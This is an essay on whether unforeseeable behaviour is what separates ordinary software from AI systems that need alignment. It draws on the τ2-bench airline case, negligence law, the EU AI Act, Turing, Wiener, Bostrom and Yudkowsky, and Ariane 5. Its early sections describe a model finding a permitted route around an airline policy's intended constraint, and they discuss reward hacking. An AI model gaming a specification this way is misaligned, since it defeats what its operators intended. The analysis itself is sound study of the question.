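# Foreseeability as the Dividing Line Between Ordinary Software and Systems That Need Alignment

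## What it means to foresee a program's behavior

Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its makers and users intend, in every situation where people use it. Engineers seldom speak of aligning a spreadsheet or a payroll program, although errors in either can do real harm. One common explanation is that developers can foresee what ordinary software will do, but not what a trained AI system will do. Some critics reply that ordinary software surprises its makers too, and others that a system's aims matter more than its predictability. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "foresee", since a person can foresee some facts about a program but not others.

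### Written programs and trained models

A programmer chooses a program's instructions. Suppose an airline wants a program to handle booking changes. The programmer writes a rule that refuses the change if the ticket is in basic economy, the cheapest class, and otherwise lists the later flights and charges the difference in fare. The computer carries out these instructions in order, so anyone can predict what will happen to a given ticket by working through them by hand, at least while the program is short.

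The developers of a trained model start instead with a large formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A modern language model has billions of them. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the output is useless. The developers pick a measure of error, called the loss, and run an optimization procedure. For each batch of training examples, the procedure computes the model's output and its loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. After many steps the outputs become useful.

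The error signal can come from different sources. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter that learns to reproduce the labels people have given to emails, marking each as spam or not. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text, so the correct answer is already in the text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and a reward function scores the results. Developers of AI assistants commonly use next-token prediction first, then reinforcement learning.

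People choose the data, the loss, the shape of the formula, and when to stop training, but nobody chooses the individual parameters, and no single parameter is the rule about basic economy. If a trained assistant refuses to change a basic economy ticket, the refusal comes from the joint effect of billions of parameters and whatever policy text the airline has put in the assistant's input. A developer would learn far less about what will happen to the next ticket from reading the parameters than from reading the programmer's rule.

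Either kind of system needs a specification, a written or implied statement of what it should and should not do. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and comparing the results with the specification. Engineers also distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it serves its purpose. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that this scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because they have no single task and so no specification to verify them against. For such systems, it proposes the more modest goal of reliably forecasting where they will work and where they will fail.

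A program can follow its specification and still behave in a way its designers did not foresee. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an example from τ2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays an airline's customer service agent. A customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The benchmark's designers expected the model to refuse, because the airline's policy forbids changes to such bookings. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, so the model upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for that cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure because its designers had not anticipated the solution. Anthropic called the solution legitimate, but added that in other contexts a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in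 a way the designers did not intend.

### Five things to foresee

The developers of an assistant that books and changes travel for the public might try to foresee its **single outputs**, meaning the exact itinerary and wording it will produce for one request. This is feasible if the assistant is a hand-written program, but if it is a trained model, they usually have to run it to find out. Many trained assistants also choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same request can produce a different output.

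The rate of a behavior can be easy to predict even when single outputs are not. Suppose the developers know that the assistant gets one booking in a hundred wrong and that the errors are independent. Over the next 10,000 bookings, they should expect about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10, and can be roughly 95 percent confident that the total will fall between 80 and 120. They still cannot predict which bookings will be wrong. The forecast also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the airline redesigns its website overnight, the change may cause a thousand errors at once, and the old rate would then be a poor guide to future errors.

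A **capability** is what the assistant can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. One success in testing is enough to show that it can rebuild a four-leg trip across two airlines after a cancellation. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt or a better tool. We also can't infer from a capability how often the assistant will use it. An assistant that can find gaps in an airline's policy might do so in one in ten conversations or almost never.

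Developers may care more about the **outcome** of a course of action. Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to get them to Lisbon by noon on Tuesday for under 400 euros. If the assistant is good at its job, its makers can confidently predict that it will succeed without knowing whether the route will go through Madrid or Zurich. Conversely, anyone with the fare table can foresee exactly what a short program that always buys the cheapest ticket will output, but the program's author may not know whether the passenger will make a forty-minute connection. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that people use generative models partly because they want output they could not have produced themselves, so it makes more sense to predict whether the result will be good or safe than to predict the result itself.

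The last thing one can foresee is the **kind of failure**. Before the τ2-bench run, someone familiar with reward hacking could have predicted that a capable agent, facing a written policy and an unhappy customer, would sometimes find a permitted route to a forbidden result. This prediction would have been correct even without specifying the cabin upgrade or how often the failure would occur. It would also have been useful, because it suggests a remedy. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes the model's technical report, in which Anthropic's staff reported that the behavior disappeared once the policy stated that its intent was to prevent any path to modification, not only direct modification.

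The claim that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of the system's behavior is meant. It is nearly true of individual outputs for every large model, but that is fairly harmless. Being unable to foresee the kinds of failure a system might have would be far more worrying, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Who predicts, and when

Foreseeability also depends on the predictor, meaning the person, program or formula that makes the forecast. The designer of the travel assistant knows the policy text, the training data and the test results. The user knows things the designer does not, such as that the passenger's two passports spell the surname differently, and may foresee a failure on that one request. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds two predictors that are not people. The system can estimate its own chance of success,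 as many machine learning systems do, or developers can train a separate program on records of earlier runs to forecast where the assistant will fail. That program can use information the assistant never receives, for example whether more powerful systems failed on similar requests.

The timing of a forecast matters as much. Before training, there is no system to examine, so forecasters have to extrapolate from other systems. Before release, the developers have the finished model and can run it repeatedly. Just before a single run, the request is also known. A prediction made after the assistant has proposed a booking, but before anyone pays for it, still counts as foresight in practice. A checking program can inspect the proposal at that point. The Valencia and Cambridge researchers call such predictors reactive and note that judging an output is easier than anticipating it, though cost,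 safety or privacy rules out this approach in some settings.

How foreseeable the cabin upgrade was depended on when someone tried to predict it. The benchmark's designers did not foresee it when they wrote the expected answer, and nobody at Anthropic had instructed the model to do it. But the company's staff saw it recur at several checkpoints (saved versions of a model that developers evaluate during training), and by then it was easy to predict that the next version would do the same.

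Some things look unpredictable only until somebody finds the pattern. The same researchers therefore define unpredictability relative to a predictor, as the smallest expected error that a given class of predictors can reach on a given budget. A developer who says "this was unpredictable" may be describing the system itself or only how hard people tried to predict it.

### Foreseen and foreseeable

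To avoid that ambiguity, this report calls a behavior *foreseen* if the developers predicted it and *foreseeable* if a diligent person with the available methods could have predicted it. The cabin upgrade was unforeseen, but there is a good case that it was foreseeable, because both rules were in the same policy and a patient reader who tried the permitted actions in pairs would have found the gap.

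Courts have long dealt with this distinction. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused by carelessness, so courts must decide which harms a person should have seen coming. Under section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, the main modern summary of the rules in the United States, whether someone took reasonable care depends mainly on the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. The law professor Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, traces this to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is careless for omitting a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. Because likelihood and severity must be foreseeable, the law uses the P and L that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, even if hindsight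 gives more accurate figures. A defendant can therefore be careless without having thought of the risk. Zipursky notes that a reasonable person sometimes has to gather information about the probability of injury, which for a software company would mean running tests.

Negligence law usually requires foresight of the kind of harm, but not of its exact course. The two leading British cases had opposite outcomes. In the first, *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the defendants carelessly spilled oil, which drifted to a wharf where the plaintiffs were welding. Molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating on the oil, and the blaze badly damaged the wharf (Merrills 2025). The court accepted that the defendants did not know, and could not fairly have been expected to know, that oil spread on water could catch fire. The Privy Council held them not liable for the fire because it was not a kind of harm they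 could have foreseen, even though the oil had also fouled the plaintiffs' slipways.

Two years later, the House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporized and exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts had rejected the claim for that reason. The Lords reversed their decision. Lord Reid said the lamp was a known source of danger, "but it behaved in an unpredictable way". This was no defense, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a lamp might get burned.

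Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe its kind. Nobody could have foreseen the harm in *Hughes* if we call it an explosion, but anybody could have if we call it a burn. Lord Jenkins simply found that distinction too fine to accept. The travel assistant's failure can also be described narrowly or broadly. The benchmark's designers missed the possibility that it would upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, but people who work with such systems expect them to find permitted routes to forbidden results. There is no neutral rule for choosing the level of description, and a writer can make almost any failure look foreseeable or unforeseeable by changing it.

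The American drafters worried about this looseness. For the separate question of which harms a careless person must pay for, they replaced foreseeability with a test of whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless, or, as Steenson (2023) puts it, whether it was of the same general type. Zipursky repeats their example of a father who hands a child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father does not owe damages for the foot, even though the drop was foreseeable, because he was careless in risking that the gun might fire. The drafters complained that the older test left people unsure "about what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time", and arguments about AI leave the same questions unanswered.

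*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets a stricter standard for harm from AI: whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it, regardless of what the designers could foresee. A standard based on available methods is workable, but including "conceivable" ones is probably too strict, since that might cover methods no one has yet built.

### The European definition of an AI system

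The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, separates AI from ordinary software by its capability to infer rather than by its unpredictability. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls this capability a key characteristic of AI systems. The recital also states that the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and exclude systems based on rules defined solely by people.

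The Commission's guidelines, first issued in draft in February 2025 and not binding on the courts, call this capability an "indispensable condition". Their examples show that the resulting line has little to do with foresight. Spam filters count as AI, and so do early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists encoded. A chess program that searches through moves and replies and scores the positions with a hand-made formula does not, although programs of this kind, including IBM's Deep Blue, play moves their programmers could not have predicted. The guidelines come closest to the idea of unforeseeability in their account of autonomy, which describes a system whose output no human has "explicitly and exactly specified", though such an output may still be easy to guess.

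Foreseeability does appear elsewhere in the Act, where it determines what companies must do. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, contains both senses of foreseeability that negligence law distinguishes. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside a system's intended purpose that may result from human behavior a reasonable provider could anticipate. "Substantial modification" depends partly on what the provider actually foresaw. It is a change that the provider had not foreseen or planned in its initial assessment of the system, and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

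The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the definition of an AI system unchanged and added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even to a provider who never intended such output if the system's design, training or capabilities make it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. The provider does not have to be able to predict any individual image for the ban to apply.

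## The case that unforeseeable behavior is the dividing line

Writers who draw the line at foreseeability are usually arguing against the older idea that a machine does only what somebody ordered it to do. If that were true, the machine's owner would only have to check the orders.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1830s the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace explained the design to English readers in *Notes by the Translator* (1843). In Note G, she warned them against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

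The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950, pointing out that her sentence does not contain the word "only", which people tend to add when they repeat it. He then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. Turing expected critics to reply that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises. He thought their view rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can write every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

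Turing ran a small example on the computer at Manchester, a program that used 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing himself could have worked out the answer by hand from the program.

More calculation would remove surprises of this sort, so they are weak grounds for a dividing line. Turing went further in discussing machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing was distinguishing ignorance of the mechanism from ignorance of the behavior. A dividing line based on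 foreseeability requires evidence that the behavior is hard to predict, but people often show only that the mechanism is poorly understood.

### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later the question came up again in the journal *Science*, this time about machines that did learn. The best known was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Programs of this type give each legal move a score, such as w₁ × command of the board + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × number of pieces, and play the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews the games it has played and changes the weights to favor positions that appeared in won games. The weights might start at 9, 4 and 4 and end at 10, 3 and 2. The programmer writes the rule for changing the weights but does not choose their final values.

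In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers machines could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics that "may be quite unforeseen". He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they can build, but worried that the understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

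Wiener concluded in 1960 that if we start a machine that we cannot interrupt in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". By his argument, people who cannot foresee what a machine will do, or stop it in time, have to check what it is for. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes Wiener's passage and remarks on how strongly it overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

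Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In extracts collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He later gave a fuller account to Burck (1964) for *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*. He said that the program beat him without using any technique unknown to people, and that its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a dull but detailed analysis that would take a person years.

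Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, granted that in one sense the designer had built all of the machine's intelligence into it. It did not follow that the designer had foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty beating his own program, and for a considerable period he lost to it rather consistently. (By Wiener's account, Samuel was no expert and won again after some instruction and practice. Burck, a year later, has the program consistently beating him.)

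Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they thought. Samuel was saying where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener was asking whether anyone can work out in time what will follow from them. A checkers program can get its goal from its programmer and still surprise him with every move. But losing to it is not strong evidence that the *kind* of behavior was unforeseeable, since Samuel knew his program would try to win.

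Samuel's reassurance is also less convincing today because it assumed that people would have to understand thinking better before they could make a machine do more of it, so that their control would grow with the machine's ability. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but thought it about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Researchers were already building machines whose connections strengthened automatically after a successful response, including the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognize letters and numbers. Today's language models descend from that line of work, and their developers can make them more capable without first understanding how they work. This doesn't give the models a will, but it removes Samuel's reason for expecting builders' understanding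 to stay ahead of their machines' abilities.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on one of Wiener's earlier and calmer papers, he called Wiener's late worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He also excused Wiener for underrating computers in 1952, saying that nobody could have foreseen how fast, cheap and complex they would become.

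### From the toaster to the general system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave this view its most careful statement in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the early 2010s. They start with machines whose designers can picture in advance what will happen. The engineers of a nuclear reactor envision specific events, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design the reactor so that none of them leads to catastrophe. The designer of a toaster envisions bread and what the heating element will do to it. The toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so if somebody puts cloth in the slot, the toaster heats the cloth, which may catch fire.

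The designer of a machine like these lists the situations they can envision, C, and checks that the machine's behavior b(c) is acceptable for every situation c in C. The claim that the machine is safe covers only those situations, so the designer tries to make the list long enough. Cloth in the toaster was missing from the list.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not fit this pattern. If a machine could do only what people had told it in detail, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to enter a good move for every possible position. There are far too many positions for that. Even with unlimited time the method would have failed, because the programmers were weaker players than Kasparov, and a table of their own moves would have played no better than they did. To get a program stronger than themselves, they "necessarily sacrificed their ability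 to predict Deep Blue's local, specific game behavior". What they could predict, and with good reason, was that the moves would tend to steer the game toward a win. (Later writers call this combination, an uncertain next move and a more certain outcome, Vingean uncertainty.)

Chess still has fixed rules and a fixed board, which the last step of the argument removes. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which their ancestors ever faced, and they have walked on the Moon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an artificial system with the same breadth, working in thousands of contexts, some of which no human has yet encountered. Nobody can write the list C for such a system, and there may be no simple description of good behavior in terms of the actions themselves. The designers have to specify good behavior by its consequences, roughly as doing whatever will not result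 in harm to people. Unlike a toaster, the system must work out the consequences of its own actions for that specification to have any effect.

The paper admits that this leaves the designer in an odd position, like an engineer who promises that an airplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, whether by flapping its wings or filling itself with helium. It also says it is hard to see what other guarantee anyone could offer for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems. Its engineers cannot verify its behavior in every context where it will operate, so they "must verify what the system is trying to do".

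This is a good argument, but it combines two differences between Deep Blue and the general system. The general system faces contexts too many and too strange to list, and its goal is too hard to write down because harm has no exact definition like the one chess rules give for a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly emphasize the contexts, but a reader could accept every step of their argument and conclude that specifying the goal is the hard part.

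They make the other qualification themselves when they conclude that a general system's specific behavior may be unpredictable "apart from its safety", even if the programmers do everything right. On this account, the makers of a well-made AI will be unable to predict which solution it will find, but they should be able to predict that the solution will be acceptable to them. Alignment is therefore the work of making that one aspect of the behavior predictable when the rest is not.

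*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum post that summarizes a longer article by its author and Max Hellriegel Holderbaum, argues that no one can verify a system's aims without predicting its actions. It considers three accounts of what it means for a system to have values. On the first, values are tendencies to act: rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Knowing a system's values then already means predicting its behavior. On the second, the system picks up its values from training. Developers must either run the system to find out what it learned, which is harmless for a chess program but not for a dangerous one, or find some independent way to predict it. On the third, engineers build the values in directly. The post calls this a technological fantasy, because the loss function is the only such thing that current systems have, and knowing it does little to help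 predict their behavior. The post concludes that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment.

The argument does show that nobody can avoid prediction by appealing to values instead. It weakens Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account less than it may seem to, because it requires developers to predict only "some aspects" of the behavior, and that account already requires them to predict one. The post then argues separately, from the theory of computation, that even this may be impossible for a sufficiently intelligent system. Some of its readers were unconvinced, including one who replied that people have never known anything in advance for certain and that most people working on alignment had long ago given up on guarantees.

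### Manheim's case that AI is not software

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about a future system. David Manheim applied a similar idea to existing systems in *AI Is Not Software* (2024), an essay for a general audience. He argues that when ordinary software fails, it does so "in ways that are entirely determined by the human's instructions". Programmers check it with unit tests, small automatic checks of cases they specified in advance, and change the code when a test fails.

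Many things on a computer are not software in this sense. People don't write unit tests for photographs, and they address problems in a video meeting by talking to the participants. Manheim puts generative AI in the same group because developers "grow" a model instead of writing it and have no specification to check it against. They test it on benchmarks, many of them designed for humans, and expect some wrong answers and some behavior that nobody anticipated.

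The best part of the essay is about repair. When an ordinary program surprises its developers, they can in principle trace the behavior to particular lines and rewrite them. Developers of a model seldom go back to the training data and training algorithm, the nearest thing it has to source code. They train it a little more or change its prompt, then check whether the behavior has gone. One commenter compared this to training a dog. So even if both kinds of system surprise people equally often, the consequences differ. A programmer who has found the faulty line knows a good deal about which other cases the fix will cover, while a developer who has trained a behavior away in the tested cases knows much less about the untested ones.

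The longest objection in the comments drew on systems engineering, the discipline of building reliable systems out of parts that may fail. The commenter said engineers deal with possible failures by multiplying probabilities, and gave the example of the steering in Tesla's Cybertruck, which has two motors, two controllers, two network links, two power supplies and at least two angle sensors. If each half of this system fails on one drive in 10,000, independently of the other, both will fail on the same drive about once in 100 million drives (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). Engineers can calculate this without foreseeing when or how a given motor will fail.

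The commenter would treat a trained model as one more part of this kind. Engineers can measure how confident the model is, use a second model to check whether the current input resembles the training data, and estimate what harm an error would do then. An ordinary outer program monitors these measurements and stops the robot or applies the brakes when the risk is too high. More dangerous applications need a stricter outer program and more models running in parallel. The commenter cited the driver-assistance company Mobileye, whose design uses three AI models to examine three separate sets of sensor data and a planner that assumes the worst of the three results.

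Manheim agreed that such methods apply to AI, but said that they apply equally to a factory or a construction project, so their success doesn't show that AI is software. He gave the example of manufacturers, who use statistical methods to reduce variation in their workers' output. These methods treat a worker as a component with variable output, but nobody concludes from this that people are the same sort of thing as motors. He also doubted that engineers were building AI systems as carefully as the commenter supposed. Even if they were, he wrote, the AI would only be "constrained by the system", which is not the same as being controlled.

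His answer supports the essay's title better than it supports a line based on foresight. The commenter relies on a forecast of the failure rate. For a trained model, such a forecast holds only if the inputs resemble those in the tests, as the commenter acknowledges, and if the parts fail roughly independently. If only one steering failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sides at once, the chance of losing both rises from one in 100 million drives to about one in a million. Models trained on much the same data can easily share a blind spot. A warehouse robot may meet both conditions, but an assistant that acts on any request from anyone, on websites that change daily, probably meets neither, and it is much closer to the general system Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

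Another commenter rejected Manheim's picture of software altogether, saying that its outputs "are not necessarily expected or expectable" either. If ordinary programs surprise their makers in the same way, unforeseeable behavior may not distinguish them from systems that need alignment.

### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

None of these writers explicitly says that a system needs alignment if and only if nobody can foresee its behavior. Their statements support more limited claims, which have different weaknesses.

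One claim is that unforeseeability is *necessary*: if developers can foresee what a system will do, it does not need alignment. Lovelace's remark suggests this if one reads it with the missing "only". Bostrom and Yudkowsky come closest to arguing for it, since on their account the designers of toasters and reactors can check the behavior directly and have no reason to ask what the machine is trying to do. Wiener's bottle factory looks like a counterexample, because anyone with the sales figures could have predicted the glut, and the trouble was the purpose the owner had given the machine. A defender can answer that an owner who had foreseen the glut would have changed the instruction, as programmers do every day. That answer seems right to the extent that the owner wants what everyone else wants, but it fails when a company foresees what its system will do to its customers and accepts it.

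The claim that unforeseeability is *sufficient*, so that every unforeseeable system needs alignment, is false. Outsiders could not predict the replies of Turing's number program, and Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but neither machine could do harm with them. Wiener's version avoids this problem by adding a condition, that people cannot interfere in time. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* offers another restricted version, in which any artificial general intelligence is dangerous if people do not know its values. One commenter noted that the step from "unpredictable" to "unsafe" needs a further premise, that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. The commenter knew of no formal statement of this premise and thought people often took it on faith. The author replied that the argument needed only the much weaker premise that ignorance is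 a reason for caution. That is sensible advice, but it is much weaker than the claim that unforeseeability determines which systems need alignment.

Unforeseeability is easier to defend as a mark that comes in degrees than as a sharp line. The less developers can foresee, the more they have to rely on the system's aims being right. Turing thought of intelligent behavior in this way, as a rather slight departure from the disciplined behavior of ordinary computation. Manheim's title draws a sharp boundary, but his reasons for it mostly come in degrees too. The signs he gives include unexpected behavior, the way developers grow a model, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of repair, and a system can show some of these more than others.

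Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves describe a case that only a graded view can classify. A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval and deliberately hides the applicants' race from it. The approval rate for black applicants falls anyway. An auditor might eventually discover that the algorithm relies on where applicants were born or used to live, but might discover nothing if the algorithm is a complicated neural network. The algorithm works in one narrow domain and makes no plans, so it is nothing like the general system in their argument. But the bank did not foresee what it would do, and had even claimed that discrimination was impossible because the algorithm was not given race data.

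## The case that ordinary software is unforeseeable too

Rocket guidance software and navigation apps can surprise their makers for much the same reasons that language models do. Some engineers go further and argue that much of what people now call alignment is work that testers have done for decades.

### Features that pass their tests separately

A participant in an online discussion of misalignment wrote a fictional incident report about a navigation app. In the report, the company had just released four changes: the app now slightly preferred routes with fewer turns, took account of collisions reported on social media or in the app, steered drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and showed fewer alternative routes. The changes did well on historical and simulated traffic, and most users liked each one in trials. The company also monitored how many vehicles any single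 collision diverted and checked that the road receiving them had room.

On an icy January day, seven collisions happened within half an hour on a road out of a ski resort. The best detour was a county road that could carry 400 vehicles an hour. The navigation app attributed each diverted car to one of the seven collisions, spread the cars almost evenly among them, and applied the limit of 400 to each collision separately. It could therefore send 2,800 vehicles an hour onto the detour, seven times what the road could carry. Phones had no reception there, so the app received no data about the jam and kept sending cars. It diverted 5,000 vehicles in two hours, and the resulting 14-mile jam stranded hundreds of people in the snow overnight.

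Testing the changes one at a time was unlikely to reveal this failure. With four changes, a patient team could test all 11 combinations of two or more, but thirty changes have more than a billion. The failure also required ice, several collisions on one road and a gap in phone coverage.

The app was partly misaligned, if misalignment means undesired behavior that comes from what a system pursues rather than from a lack of ability. The app had no information about the jam, which is a lack of ability. But it was also enforcing a limit for each collision when its designers wanted a limit for each road, and a faster computer would have enforced the same wrong limit. This is a specification bug, because the app did what its designers specified instead of what they wanted. Few people would call the app misaligned, though many probably would if a language model had been directing the traffic. One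 could also ask whether the company's staff had tested and monitored the software well enough to know what they were releasing.

Something similar happened in 2017, when the directions app Waze led California drivers into the Skirball wildfires as they tried to evacuate, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 22*. A traffic model that rates roads only by congestion will favor the empty roads near a fire. The database lists this as an AI incident, but hand-written rules could produce the same failure.

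### The loss of Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. People had written all of its software, with none of it learned from data. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of a single number.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement, with one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One routine aligned the measuring platform before launch and had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4's engineers wanted this so they could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating the full alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5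 had a different launch sequence and did not need it.

The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 moved sideways much faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The software then reported a fault and shut down the processor, as its specification required after any such error. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

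Each of these decisions had a reason. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, and because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup could take over, but here the backup had the same design error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the supplier was only following the specification it had received.

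The board's findings suggest that the failure was foreseeable, although nobody foresaw it. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The project originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software substitutes. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, adds that tests and reviews had already led to thousands of corrections. The engineers had the means to find this fault too, but they didn't know where to look.

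### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to fail in this way. He classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when one step follows quickly from another, leaving little room to stop or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact in simple ways, while a university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to correct a mistake.

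Nuclear plants and space missions are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such systems small faults will occasionally combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

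Ariane 5 fits this account well. The shutdown rule was a safety device, an obsolete routine could disable a vital unit, and both units failed within a tenth of a second. The navigation app fits less well, because its failure took two hours and anybody watching the county road could have raised the alarm. Perrow's critics point out that air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. But if Perrow is even roughly right, people can read all of a system's code and understand every part of it, and still fail to foresee what the whole will do.

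### Forecasting failures that nobody can list

In one respect, software is harder to predict than older machinery. An engineer who has shown that a bridge can hold 40 tons can be confident that it will hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that programs lack this continuity. A program can handle one value and fail on the next, and its failures come more from particular combinations of events than from too much of any identifiable stress. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that failures can also be hard to reproduce because they may depend on what other programs are doing on the same computer.

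Engineers therefore try to forecast how often a program will fail without saying when or how. A software reliability growth model uses the failures that testers have found and repaired so far to estimate how reliable the program has become. One simple model assumes that the failure rate falls by a constant factor with each repair:

ln pᵢ = a + b·i

Here pᵢ is the probability that the i-th bug causes a failure on a given input, and a and b come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli fitted this model to a program whose first bug caused a failure on 98 percent of inputs and whose sixth caused one on about 0.08 percent. They obtained a = 0.2358 and b = −1.415, so each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value (e⁻¹·⁴¹⁵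 ≈ 0.24).

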